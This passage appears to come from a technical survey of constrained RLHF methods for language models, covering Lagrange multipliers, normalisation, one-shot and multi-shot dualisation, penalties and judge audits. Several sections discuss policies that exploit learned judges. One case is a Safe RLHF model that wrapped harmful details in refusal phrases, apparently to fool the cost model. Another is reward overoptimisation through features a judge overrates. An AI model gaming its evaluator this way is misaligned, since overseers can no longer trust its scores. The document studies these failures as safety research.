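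The same dependence on λ affects oscillation. The multiplier's effective step is αλ², which is 0.0004 at λ = 0.1 and 1 at λ = 5. With a policy step of 0.00000965, the nominal step-size ratio r rises from about 41 to about 104,000 over that range. The quadratic model's thresholds do not apply directly, since the policy step also changes with λ. But a loop that is well damped at small λ may oscillate widely at large λ, so a test at one value is little evidence of how the loop behaves at the other.

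Dai and colleagues, like Stooke and colleagues, divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ, so the cost has a weight of 0.09 at λ = 0.1 and 0.83 at λ = 5. If λ starts at 0.1, a violation of 1 lasting 100 updates raises that weight only to 0.14.

This division also explains why half of the KL penalty goes into the reward and half into the cost. If β is the penalty's coefficient, its weight in the combined objective is

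(β/2 + λβ/2) / (1 + λ) = β/2

With β = 0.1, the KL penalty's weight stays at 0.05 for every λ, so its damping does not disappear as λ rises. The policy step also includes a loss, not divided by 1 + λ, that keeps the model close to its original instruction data. The coefficient of this loss was 8 in round 1, 2 in round 2 and 1 in round 3.

### Human checks and fixed-weight comparisons

Crowdworkers labelled 53.1% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, and 2.5% of the final model's. They also compared answers in pairs, and Dai and colleagues used these comparisons to compute Elo scores. By the usual Elo formula, human raters would prefer the final model to Alpaca-7B about 80% of the time for harmlessness and 89% for helpfulness. GPT-4's comparisons gave 82% and 80%, respectively.

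These human labels are better evidence than the cost model's own scores, because the two would have diverged if the policy had exploited the cost model. They are not fully independent, because the project's crowdworkers also supplied the labels that trained the cost models. A blind spot in the labelling guidelines could therefore affect both training and evaluation. The improvement also reflects three rounds of new prompts, labels and judges, so it does not measure the effect of the multiplier alone.

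A comparison with fixed weights comes closer to isolating that effect. Dai and colleagues trained models on the reward minus ν times the cost, for seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even ν = 1 and ν = 2 gave smaller improvements than the live multiplier. GPT-4 judged this comparison, without the human check that supports the overall result.

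In testing between rounds, the researchers found that the first-round model sometimes opened and closed an answer with a refusal but gave harmful details in between. They describe this as an intermediate state on the way to a model that is both helpful and harmless. The policy may also have been exploiting a cost model that scored answers as too safe when they contained refusal phrases. The examples alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the researchers trained new cost models on answers from the latest policy, so annotators could label such answers before the next round.

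Dai and colleagues plot λ against the moving average of the cost for the first round. They report that λ shrinks once the model satisfies the constraint, which keeps the model from sacrificing helpfulness for unneeded safety. The first round used their gentlest settings, a ceiling of 0 and a step size α of 0.01, so the plot does not show how the loop behaves with the stricter ceiling and four times larger step of the later rounds.

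### Collapse and a cap in the multimodal version

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, applied the method to models that take images as well as text. They found that training was highly unstable and that plain multiplier updates could make the model collapse. When performance stopped improving, they often could not tell whether the cause was the preference data, the training settings or constrained optimisation itself. To stabilise training, they returned to the ordinary additive update and kept λ between zero and a maximum.

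The training curve has three phases. At the start, the average cost is above its limit, and the multiplier λ quickly climbs to its maximum and stays there while unsafe answers become less likely. Then λ, the reward and the cost oscillate, with the cost close to its limit. Finally, the reward and cost settle and λ falls from its maximum to zero.

While λ is at its maximum, the loop is equivalent to training with a fixed weight. Ji and colleagues interpret the final fall to zero as a sign that the model has learned to satisfy the constraint while improving its answers. This is plausible if the reward does not itself favour unsafe answers, because the policy then has no reason to return to them. But λ also fell to zero in Han's runs with understated harm scores, where the policy violated the true constraint. The fall could also be the downward half of a long oscillation, and only further training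 would show whether λ rises again.

GPT-4o judged safety and helpfulness by comparing answers from each trained model with answers from the original. For Qwen2-VL-7B, it preferred the constrained model in 68.9% of safety comparisons and 72.0% of helpfulness comparisons on the main evaluation set. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures were 57.9% and 77.0%, while training for safety alone reached 95.7% on safety. GPT-4o appears to have supplied preference labels for the training data too, so its errors could affect both the constraint and the evaluation. Win rates also do not measure the share of harmful answers, so they do not show whether the average cost stayed under a meaningful limit.

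The researchers also varied the starting value of λ on Qwen2-VL-7B. When λ stayed fixed at that value, helpfulness and safety depended strongly on it, and extreme values produced gibberish. With a live multiplier, the helpfulness and safety win rates both ended at about 70% for every starting value. In a separate test, the researchers varied the amount of preference data. With 5,000 preference pairs, the reward model ranked 82.2% of test pairs correctly, but the cost model, which judges the constraint, ranked only 54.5% correctly, barely better than chance. With 30,000 pairs, the cost model reached 80.4%. A developer with little data could therefore have a usable reward model but a nearly useless cost model, and λ would still respond to the cost model's average score.

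### Reward scores that stop tracking quality

Training can raise a reward model's score past the point where higher scores mean better text. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem. According to Girgis and colleagues, the method sets a threshold for each component of a multi-part reward and uses Lagrange multipliers to adjust the components' weights during training.

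Such a point exists because a reward model learns from a limited set of answers. At first, the policy can raise its score by fixing real faults, such as leaving out a step. Once it has fixed most of them, the remaining gains come increasingly from features that the model overrates, such as a confident tone. Suppose that real quality, H, equals the judge's score s up to 5, and that above 5

H = s − 0.25(s − 5)²

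In this invented example, a judged score of 6 corresponds to a real score of 5.75, a judged 7 to a real 6, a judged 8 to a real 5.75 and a judged 9 to a real 5. The real score peaks when the judged score is 7, so a developer would want to hold the judged score near 7 instead of maximising it.

In the concise-answer case, the objective pulls the rating down, and an ordinary floor makes the multiplier raise it to 7, but no further once the loop has settled. If the objective includes the judged score, it pulls the rating up, and the developer needs a ceiling at 7 instead. In both cases, oscillation lowers real quality even when the average score is right. If the score swings smoothly between 6 and 8, it averages 7, but real quality averages 5.875 instead of 6.

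Finding the peak requires a measure of quality that does not come from the judge. A developer could raise the score in an unconstrained run, save copies of the model as it rises, and ask people to rate answers from each copy. With several judges, the developer cannot safely do this for one judge at a time. If a helpfulness judge and a politeness judge both reward long answers, raising one score also raises the other, and the best threshold for each depends on how strongly training optimizes both.

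A threshold found this way is valid only for similar training conditions. If a new version of the judge adds 0.5 to every score, the peak in the example moves to 7.5. Holding the score at 7 then gives a real quality of 5.94, a loss of only 0.06, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. With a plain floor on the rising part of the curve, most of the added 0.5 becomes a loss of real quality.

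A change in how the policy earns its score is more serious. If the policy finds a new phrase that the judge overrates, a score of 7 may mean much worse text than before, and the old threshold will not reveal the change. A different starting model, a weaker KL penalty or new prompts could have the same effect. The developer would have to collect new human ratings after each such change, much as Dai and colleagues collected new labels in every round, though they kept the ceiling at −3 for the last two rounds.

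### Normalising a combined reward within a group

In the driving experiment described earlier, a multiplier near its maximum failed to enforce its constraint because GRPO normalised the combined reward and cost within each group of answers. Girgis and colleagues give the general formula behind this. If S is the combined score and σ_S its standard deviation within a group of answers, a cost with multiplier λ_k and standard deviation σ_k gets an effective weight of

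λ_k σ_k / σ_S

Because σ_S depends on every multiplier, changing one multiplier changes the weight of every term. For example, if a reward and two costs are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1, and both multipliers are 1, then σ_S is √3 and every term has a weight of 0.58. Raising the first multiplier to 5 raises σ_S to √27. The first cost then has a weight of 0.96, while the reward and the second cost each fall to 0.19, even though the second multiplier is unchanged.

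Within one group, the common divisor leaves the ratios between the terms unchanged, but the balance shifts because each prompt has its own divisor. In an extreme case, all answers to a prompt earn the same reward, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. λ then scales both the remaining cost term and its standard deviation, so it cancels too, and for that prompt a multiplier of 0.01 has the same effect on the policy as a multiplier of 10.

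This cancellation probably explains a result from the grid world, where an agent earns a reward for reaching a goal and incurs a cost for stepping on lava. With fixed weights and combined normalisation, Girgis and colleagues found that even the smallest lava weight they tried, 0.01, brought lava visits close to their minimum. With a live multiplier, the effective weights of the goal and the lava swapped order during training.

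Combined normalisation can also amplify a judge's noise. Suppose reward and cost have a correlation of 0.9 because more helpful answers also tend to be more harmful. At λ = 1, the two largely cancel, so the combined score has a variance of 0.2, compared with 2 if they were uncorrelated. Judge noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 then accounts for 20% of the variance instead of 2%. Dividing by σ_S scales up this noise along with the remaining signal. A multiplier that balances reward against cost well can therefore make the policy step noisier.

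The repair by Girgis and colleagues, separate normalisation, has the form

A = λ_R Z_R − Σ_k λ_k Z_k

Each Z is a score minus its group mean, divided by its own standard deviation. The multipliers on these Z terms, including the reward's weight λ_R, always sum to 1, so raising one still lowers the others. With a single constraint, this is equivalent to Safe RLHF's division by 1 + λ. But the remaining coupling is the same for every prompt and does not depend on how the scores vary within a group. The paper acknowledges that the repaired update does not exactly follow the original Lagrangian.

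With a learned judge, separate normalisation can amplify noise in the costs. It gives four answers with costs of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 the same normalised values as four answers with costs of 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the small differences are only judge noise, that noise gets the full weight λ_k. Combined normalisation would have given it almost no weight, as long as the rewards differed. The experiments could not reveal this problem because fixed rules set every cost to 0 or 1, so the costs within a group were either identical or clearly different.

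### Measured effects of the repair

In the driving task, the training target for each constraint was 99% compliance. On the recorded scenes of a difficult test set, the model stayed on the drivable area in 78.9% of cases before reinforcement learning, 88.7% after training with combined normalisation and 92.8% with separate normalisation, still well below the target. Separate normalisation also reduced the score for progress along the route from 0.868 to 0.796. The simulator checked compliance by rule, with no learned judge or human rater.

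The experiment closest to the concise-answer case used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Girgis and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 with short answers as the objective and constraints on correctness, format and giving a whole number as the answer.

| Model size | Correct, combined | Correct, separate | Tokens, combined | Tokens, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.0% | 71.2% | 247 | 293 |
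| 3 billion | 75.1% | 80.2% | 335 | 350 |
| 7 billion | 73.1% | 88.7% | 120 | 257 |

At the largest size, combined normalisation cut answer length by more than half but lowered correctness by nearly 16 percentage points. One would expect this loss if the length term outweighed the correctness constraint in many groups. For example, when all answers to an easy problem are correct, only length distinguishes them. A PPO-based method, which does not normalise within groups, reached 89.1% correctness with 328 tokens at the same size. However, it did much worse than separate normalisation on the two smaller models, so avoiding group normalisation is not enough on its own.

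These correctness figures need no second check because they come from comparing answers with known solutions, without a judge. The paper describes its thresholds as training targets, not as acceptable levels of correctness, so the table compares two ways of weighting the terms and does not test whether a floor held. None of the experiments discussed here that have published results puts a floor on judged helpfulness or on similarity to a reference text. A helpfulness judge would probably make the task harder than GSM8K does, because making an answer very short could change the judge's score without changing a solution checker's result.

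### A token budget as a comparison without a judge

*LACONIC* constrains a token count, so its experiments show how much instability remains when the judge is not the problem. The dual update is

λ ← clip(λ + η(L̄/B − 1), 0, Λ)

where L̄ is the average length in the batch, B is the budget, η is the multiplier's step and Λ is a cap. The policy step uses a different cost, max(L/B − 1, 0), where L is the length of one answer. An answer below the budget therefore incurs no cost for the policy, but it still lowers the average that drives λ.

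Deliberately using different signals in the two updates prevents answer length and accuracy from collapsing. If both updates use the plain cost L/B − 1, an answer of 200 tokens always beats an equally good one of 400, even when both are far below the budget. In one run with a small mathematics model, this drove the average length below 10 tokens and cut accuracy from 40% to 8%. The multiplier could not correct this quickly because L̄/B − 1 is never below −1, so λ falls by at most η per update. In another run, with η = 0.002 and a cap of 0.3, λ would take at least 150 updates, half the run, to fall from the cap to zero.

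The collapsed model recovered to a final accuracy of 37.2%, the same as with the clipped cost, so testing only the final model would not have revealed the collapse. Recovery might be harder with a learned judge. During the collapse, a token counter and a solution checker still measured correctly, but a helpfulness judge would have had to score fragments unlike the answers in its training data.

With the clipped cost, the policy no longer optimises the exact Lagrangian, which can lower its reward. *LACONIC* proves that, under idealised updates, the loss in average reward compared with the best policy within the budget is at most λ♯C(π*), where λ♯ is the multiplier's final value and C(π*) is that policy's average clipped cost. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, a maximum length of 4,000 and a multiplier cap of 0.3, the loss could reach 19 percentage points of accuracy. The measured drop was much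 smaller. Ordinary GRPO training averaged 48.4% over four mathematics benchmarks with 3,484 tokens per answer, and the version with a 1,500-token budget averaged 48.3% with 2,119 tokens.

Changing the step size η had little effect. Values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01 gave accuracies of 47.6%, 48.3% and 48.2%, with average lengths between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens. The published curves show λ for several step sizes and budgets, and the average length settled near the budget during training. Training with an exact measurement, a clipped cost and a cap therefore worked across a tenfold range of step sizes, though these runs do not show how much each of the three contributed.

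*LACONIC* achieves this with combined normalisation, which Girgis and colleagues advise against. In its runs with a fixed λ, answers averaged 3,396 tokens at λ = 0.001 and 1,528 tokens at λ = 0.05. This suggests that the cancellation described above is limited, since the two averages would be similar if λ cancelled for most prompts. Prompts with both correct and incorrect answers, where λ does not cancel, may account for much of the difference. Combined normalisation therefore seems less harmful with one clipped constraint than with several constraints.

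The model scored 47.1% with a live multiplier and a budget of 1,000 tokens, compared with 41.5% when λ was fixed at 0.05. It also used more tokens with the live multiplier, 1,643 compared with 1,528. One possible reason for the higher score is that the live multiplier can fall once the answers are short enough, after which training concentrates on accuracy.

The models exceeded their token budgets on new problems even though length was counted exactly. The model trained with a budget of 1,500 tokens averaged 2,119 on the four benchmarks and 3,458 on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The budget applied to the training prompts, where answers could not exceed about 4,000 tokens, while the benchmarks allowed 32,000. A minimum judge score would also be enforced only on the training prompts, and the judge's accuracy might change on new ones.

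## Language-model methods that take the multiplier out of the live loop

Several methods avoid the oscillations of a live multiplier. Some compute λ before training starts, some let the policy settle before each change in λ, and others use a penalty or filter that doesn't depend on past violations. All still rely on a judge to measure the constraint.

### Solving for the multiplier first

The exact formula for the best policy at a fixed λ, introduced with the concise-answer example, follows from a short argument. For one prompt, let S(y) = R(y) + λ(J(y) − 7). The policy maximises the average of S(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). At the maximum, this quantity must be the same for every answer, or the policy could do better by moving probability from one answer to another. Therefore

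π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) exp(S(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this policy back into the objective gives β ln Z. Averaged over prompts, this is

D(λ) = β E_x[ ln E_{y∼π_ref} exp((R + λ(J − 7))/β) ]

D does not depend on the trained policy, so λ is the only unknown. The slope of D is the average rating under π_λ minus 7. The curvature of D is the variance of the ratings for each prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. This is never negative, so D is convex. Its minimum over λ ≥ 0 is where the average rating is 7, or at λ = 0 if the floor does not bind.

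Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the reference model gives equally often. The short one has 100 tokens and a rating of 5, and the long one has 300 tokens and a rating of 8. With β = 1, the odds of the long answer are exp(−2 + 3λ).

| λ | Probability of the long answer | Average rating | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 5.36 | −1.566 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 6.13 | −2.219 |
| 0.898 | 67% | 7.00 | −2.390 |
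| 1.2 | 83% | 7.50 | −2.309 |

An average of 7 requires odds of 2, so λ = (2 + ln 2)/3 = 0.898. A developer can find this value before training the policy.

The same calculation gives a wrong result if the judge's scores are wrong. If the judge overrates both answers by 0.8, the solution is λ = 0.532 and the true average is 6.2, the same offset as in a live loop. If it overrates only the short answer, giving it a 6, the solution is λ = 1 and the true average is 6.5. Here λ is higher than the correct value but the true average is still below the floor, so a large multiplier does not show that the constraint holds.

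### One-shot dualisation

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, turn this calculation into a training method. Their constraint requires the trained model's average safety score to exceed the reference model's by a margin b. Comparing the two scores cancels any error that is the same for all answers to a prompt. In the two-answer example, the reference model's true average is 6.5, so a floor of 7 means a margin of 0.5, and overrating both answers by 0.8 has no effect. But if only the short answer is overrated by 0.8, the true average comes out at 7.25 instead of 7, and the model's answers are longer and more helpful than the developer asked for.

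The model-based version, MoCAN, has three steps:

1. Sample answers from the reference model and score them with a reward model and a safety model.
2. Estimate D(λ) from these scores and minimise it.
3. Label pairs of answers using the combined score R + λJ, and train the policy on them.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without reinforcement learning. For each pair, the method labels answer y₁ as preferred with probability σ(S(y₁) − S(y₀)), as in the Bradley-Terry model.

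The preference-based version, PeCAN, needs no separate scoring models. It first trains one model on helpfulness comparisons and another on safety comparisons. If π_g is the safety-trained model, then β ln(π_g(y)/π_ref(y)) equals the safety score up to a constant for each prompt, which cancels in the margin. The rest of the procedure is the same as in MoCAN. PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN in the experiments, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to inaccurate log-probabilities in the first two models.

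Neither version can oscillate, because λ is fixed before policy training starts. Most of the extra computation goes to sampling and scoring. Huang and colleagues used 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the same scores can be reused for any margin or value of β. They found that using fewer than about 100 answers per prompt tended to make λ too large, especially for strict margins. A small sample contains few very safe answers, so it takes a larger λ to reach the same average.

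The theory also covers errors in the judge. Let ε be the typical error in the difference between two of the reference model's answers (a root mean square), and let w = π(y)/π_ref(y). The shortfall below the required margin is then at most

ε (1 + √E_ref[w²]) / √2

The guarantee weakens as distribution shift increases. If the new policy concentrates on answers that make up 1% of the reference model's output, E_ref[w²] is at least 100 and the factor multiplying ε is at least 7.8, so an error of 0.1 could cause a shortfall of 0.78 or more. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) also points out that the results assume the truly best policy passes the constraint under the learned judge, which is hard to verify.

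### How closely a real network follows the formula

A network with a limited set of parameters may not reach π_λ. Huang and colleagues tested this on Alpaca-7B, with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. For eight values of λ, they compared the predicted change in safety score with the change measured after training. The prediction fell within the 95% confidence interval in six cases and slightly below it in the other two. For the three largest values of λ, the middle of the interval was 0.1 to 0.2 points below the prediction. The same cost model supplied the predictions and the measurements, so the comparison doesn't test the judge's accuracy.

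*Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports much less accurate results from the one-shot method with the same starting model, scoring models and β. The paper's multi-shot alternative updates λ several times. After each round of policy training, it samples new answers from the trained model, measures their average safety, and adjusts λ by the step size η times the shortfall.

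A multi-shot method corrects errors that the formula cannot predict. In the two-answer example, suppose the network achieves only 80% of the intended change in log-odds. With λ = 0.898, the average rating is then 6.91. A multi-shot method would measure this shortfall and raise λ to 0.955, which brings the average rating to 7.

The table gives the improvement over the starting model on test prompts.

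| Required safety gain | Safety, one-shot | Safety, multi-shot | Helpfulness, one-shot | Helpfulness, multi-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 3.47 | 7.33 | 9.27 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 3.47 | 7.48 | 9.27 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 5.76 | 7.25 | 9.77 |
| 6 | 5.23 | 6.15 | 8.43 | 8.85 |
| 7 | 6.50 | 7.14 | 6.93 | 8.63 |
| 8 | 9.29 | 8.73 | 4.39 | 7.04 |
| 9 | 9.57 | 11.42 | 4.27 | 6.88 |

The one-shot method missed the required gain in five of seven cases, and the multi-shot method missed it in one. The average distance from the target was 1.5 points for the one-shot method and 0.7 for the multi-shot method, although the multi-shot method overshot a target of 9 by more than the one-shot method did. The identical multi-shot results for targets of 3 and 4 suggest that both rows describe the same model.

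The poor one-shot results are hard to reconcile with those of Huang and colleagues, whose model gained 2.5 to 3.1 points when the predicted gain was 2.8. Zhang and colleagues used 64 answers per prompt instead of 128 and trained for four passes over the data instead of three, but neither difference clearly explains the gap. Sampling fewer answers should make λ too large, which would increase safety.

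It is also unclear how much the changing λ contributed to the multi-shot method's advantage. In the run with a target of 9, λ stayed between about 0.81 and 0.835, yet the safety gain rose from 5.4 after the first round to 11.3 after the second. The additional policy training probably caused this jump, since λ changed so little. The researchers also chose among the rounds using a validation set.

Their theory does not predict an advantage for the multi-shot method either. Let ν measure how far the network's policies can be from an arbitrary policy, and let M bound the size of the reward and constraint scores. The error in the constraint under the one-shot method is at most

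√(2L(M + β + Mλ*)ν)

where L is the largest curvature of D. With M = 10, β = 0.1, λ* = 1, L = 10 and ν = 0.01, this allows an error of 2 points. If the two methods arrive at the same λ, the bound for the multi-shot method is at least twice as large.

### Letting the policy settle between updates

The multi-shot method works like the slow multiplier in the quadratic model, because the policy mostly settles before each dual update. It approximates gradient descent on D, so if the policy is fully optimised before each update and errors are small, λ does not overshoot when η is below 1/L. In the two-answer example, the curvature at the solution is 2, so λ does not overshoot near the solution when η is below 0.5.

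Zhang and colleagues used step sizes of 0.0005 and 0.01 in the runs they plotted, and started λ at the one-shot solution. They report that this warm start reduces the instability known from earlier iterative methods. Steps this small prevent swings, but they let λ correct only a small part of a large error in four rounds.

The multi-shot method trained for four rounds of about 40 minutes each, the same total training time as the one-shot method. Sampling and scoring 38,400 new answers took about 50 minutes per round, on separate GPUs. In total, the multi-shot method took about 5.5 hours per model, roughly 170 minutes more than the one-shot method. It would take far longer if each round trained the policy until it stopped improving.

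Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with live-loop training, but they used a second judge, GPT-4o-mini. It rated the multi-shot model higher than the one-shot model on both helpfulness and safety at most constraint levels. On 100 adversarial prompts, it rated the multi-shot model safer at every level. These ratings make it less likely that the method merely exploited the cost model.

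### Primal-dual preference optimisation

Du and colleagues avoid training a separate reward or cost model. They first train a model π_R on helpfulness comparisons with DPO. The formula for the best policy then links the cost to the policy:

C(y) = [β ln(π_R(y)/π_ref(y)) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))] / λ + constant

Inserting this into the Bradley-Terry model for safety comparisons gives a loss of

−ln σ( (β/λ) [ln(π(y_s)/π_R(y_s)) − ln(π(y_h)/π_R(y_h))] )

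where y_s is the safer answer and y_h the more harmful one. This is ordinary DPO on safety comparisons, with the helpful model as the reference and β/λ as the KL weight. A larger λ lets the policy move farther from the helpful model.

With λ fixed, there is no dual update and so no oscillation. But there is also no enforced ceiling on cost, because comparisons don't measure absolute safety. The developer trains a model at each of several values of λ, measures the models' safety and picks one of them. Du and colleagues tried the values 1 to 4.

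Their adaptive version starts from the model trained with λ = 2 and trains it for less than one more hour, using a cost model to measure the current policy and update λ. This briefly brings back the live loop. The short phase limits how far a swing can develop, but it may end before λ has settled.

The full algorithm in their theorem differs from both versions in that human annotators label sampled answers as safe or unsafe for each dual update, and the fraction labeled unsafe gives the cost. This would remove the learned judge from the dual update, but the researchers considered it too expensive for their experiments. The theorem also concerns a policy drawn at random from all K rounds, so it does not establish last-iterate convergence. Its error bound includes a term proportional to 1/√K and others that depend on the amount and coverage of the preference data. The theorem does not account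 for the limits of a real network.

### Comparisons with live-loop training

The two comparisons with Safe RLHF support different conclusions. Huang and colleagues compared MoCAN with the model from the first round of Safe RLHF, using GPT-4-turbo to judge the answers. MoCAN had the best tradeoff between helpfulness and safety of all the methods tested.

Du and colleagues compared their models with the live-loop model from the third round, using the first-round reward and cost models as judges. The live-loop model did better than all of theirs, including the adaptive version, on prompts from the Safe RLHF project, but their models did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their fixed-λ training fits on one GPU with 96 GB of memory, which they report is too little for the live-loop method.

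Neither comparison isolates the effect of oscillation. The live-loop models were trained with PPO and the others with DPO, and the third-round model also had newer data and judges. In both comparisons, other models scored the answers.

### Fixed penalties

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the multiplier with a constant weight and penalises only violations:

maximise J_R − λ max(J_C, 0)

J_R is the average reward, and J_C is the amount by which the average cost exceeds its ceiling. Because λ never changes, it cannot lag behind the policy. The method also avoids retraining for different multipliers, unless the developer has to search for a suitable weight.

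The best policy under the penalty, π̂, must score at least as well on the penalized objective as the constrained solution, π*, which has no violation. The violation v of π̂ therefore satisfies λv ≤ J_R(π̂) − J_R(π*). If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, this gives v ≤ 2R_max/λ. The paper states the bound as R_max/λ, which holds if rewards are never negative. With R_max = 10, guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.1 requires λ = 200 under the first bound and λ = 100 under the second.

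In the quadratic model, any penalty weight above λ* eliminates the violation, so λ = 1.5 would work when λ* = 1. A fixed penalty therefore works across a wide range of weights, whereas an ordinary fixed multiplier must be set to exactly the right value. But the bound assumes that training finds the best policy, which may not happen with a real network.

The penalty can still make the policy jitter, because it switches on and off at the ceiling. When the judge's batch average is noisy, the penalty sometimes switches at the wrong time. With a = b = c = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the policy settles about 0.12 points below the ceiling for λ = 10, but about 0.07 points above it for λ = 1.25. A weight just above λ* is therefore too small when the judge is noisy.

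Human evaluators preferred answers from *Certifiable Safe RLHF* in about 60% of comparisons. The method also uses a new cost model, trained on safe and unsafe labels instead of pairwise comparisons, so this result does not show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

### Log barriers

A log barrier adds μ ln(J̄ − 7) to the objective, where J̄ is the average rating and μ is a small constant. *L3Ms* (2025) applies this approach to language models. The gradient of the barrier gives helpfulness a weight of

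μ / (J̄ − 7)

This weight replaces λ. It rises as the average approaches the floor and depends only on the current rating, so it does not lag the way a running sum does. The added computation is negligible once the developer has the scores.

In the quadratic model with a = b = c = 1, a barrier with μ = 0.1 leaves the policy 0.09 points above the floor. Reducing μ to 0.01 shrinks this margin to 0.01 but makes the objective about eight times more curved near the solution, so the policy needs smaller steps. If a network cannot reach the ideal policy, it may settle at a different margin or lose more reward, but an exact measurement would still show whether it is above the floor.

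The barrier works only above the floor, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. Training must start with a policy that satisfies the constraint, or with a temporarily lower floor. Even when the policy satisfies the constraint, noise can push a batch average below the floor. If the batch average has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the policy is 0.09 above the floor, this will happen in about 18% of batches. The developer then needs a larger margin, larger batches or a fallback penalty.

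### Filtering with several judges

*The Perfect Blend* (2024), from Meta, uses several constraint judges and filters out outputs that fail them. Filtering needs no multiplier, since each answer either passes or fails. Unlike a constraint on the average, it acts on each answer separately.

The number of answers a developer must generate depends on the pass rate. Suppose half of a model's answers are harmful, and a judge misses 10% of these and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. It accepts 52.5% of all answers, so the developer must generate about 1.9 answers for each one accepted, and 9.5% of the accepted answers are still harmful. If the judge always misses the same kind of harm, filtering again does not help, and training for reward may make such answers more common.

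Adding judges can catch more kinds of failure but also increases wrongful rejections. Five independent judges that each reject 5% of good answers together reject 23% of them. Training a real network on accepted answers adds another source of error, because its new answers may still fail.

### After a change of judge

The table below lists the work required when a new judge replaces the old one. The entries are deduced from the formulas, not from experiments.

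| Method | Multiplier or penalty | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot, model-based | Re-score the stored answers and recompute λ | Retrain |
| One-shot, preference-based | Collect new safety comparisons, retrain the safety model and recompute λ | Retrain |
| Multi-shot | Further dual updates correct λ | Continue for more rounds |
| Preference optimisation, fixed λ | Choose λ again | Retrain on new comparisons |
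| Preference optimisation, adaptive phase | Run the phase again with the new cost model | Continue, or retrain if the comparisons changed |
| Fixed penalty | Keep the weight only if it exceeds the new λ* | Continue |
| Log barrier | The weight adjusts at once, if the average is still above the floor | Continue |
| Filtering | Check the pass thresholds | Filter new answers and continue |

With the one-shot method, a developer can estimate the effect of a new judge before any retraining, because re-scoring stored answers gives the new λ and the expected rating. If the judge changes after the developer has labelled the training pairs, the change does not affect the policy. This protects against a judge that becomes too lenient, but it also preserves the old judge's errors.

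The developer has to use the same judge for computing λ and for labelling the pairs. In the two-answer example, suppose the developer sets λ to 0.898 and then labels the pairs with a new judge that halves the difference between the two ratings. Training on those labels would give the long answer a probability of 34%, and the true average would be 6.03 instead of 7. If the new judge were only uniformly more or less lenient, it would do no harm, because the labels depend only on the differences between ratings.

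A change in the scale of the judge's scores can also make a fixed penalty too weak. In the quadratic model, halving all score differences doubles λ* from 1 to 2. A penalty of 1.5, which was sufficient before the change, then leaves a permanent violation of 0.25 points on the original scale.

With a log barrier, if the judge becomes 0.1 points stricter, a policy that scored 0.09 points above the floor can fall below it, where the barrier is undefined. If the judge instead becomes 0.5 points more lenient, the constraint's weight falls immediately and the policy settles with its true quality about 0.35 points below the floor. The weight doesn't swing as a live multiplier would, so a plot of it would give little warning that quality had dropped.

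## Audits of how judges change and fail during training

A multiplier responds to the judge's average score. That average can move because someone replaced the judge, because training changed the policy's answers, or for both reasons at once, and the dual update treats all of these alike. A developer who keeps the earlier judge and some earlier answers can tell them apart by computing four averages. With invented ratings and the floor of 7, these might be:

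| | Earlier answers | Later answers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier judge | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Later judge | 7.1 | 7.6 |

The training log would show only that the score rose from 6.8 to 7.6, from violating the floor to satisfying it. Replacing the earlier judge with the later one raises the score of the earlier answers by 0.3, and the earlier judge scores the later answers only 0.2 higher than the earlier ones. The remaining 0.3 arises because the later judge is especially lenient towards the later answers. None of these scores is a human rating, so real helpfulness could have risen or fallen.

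None of the studies introduced in this section used a live multiplier. Among the earlier experiments, Han's measured a frozen judge's errors during runs with a live multiplier. The multiplier effects described below therefore follow from the update rule, not from experiments.

### A new judge for the same answers

Yang and colleagues had eight judges evaluate fixed answers. The judges were four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. Three of the four datasets contain pairs of answers with a known preference: 419 adversarial pairs from LLMBar, 894 from PandaLM and 1,997 from Chatbot Arena. The fourth contains 200 single answers with three-level labels.

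One study made 18 comparisons between each judge and the next in its series, using three sets of pairs. After correction for the number of tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a significant gain. It raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and also helped on Chatbot Arena. Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points. A larger judge was not always better. On PandaLM, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 76.9%, while the 1.7-billion version scored 77.9%.

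Two judges can be similarly accurate without being interchangeable in training. If each is right on 85% of pairs, they can disagree on as many as 30%, because their mistakes may fall on different pairs. The significance test in this audit compares the number of mistakes one judge corrects with the number it adds. It would therefore detect no change if a replacement judge corrected 50 of the old judge's mistakes and added 50 new ones, even though the policy step would receive 100 different verdicts.

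A new judge can also respond differently to length. When Yang and colleagues padded answers with harmless filler text, the measured bias towards length was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. In the concise-answer case, replacing that Qwen3 model with a MiniMax model would probably make the rating fall less as answers get shorter, so the multiplier would settle at a different value.

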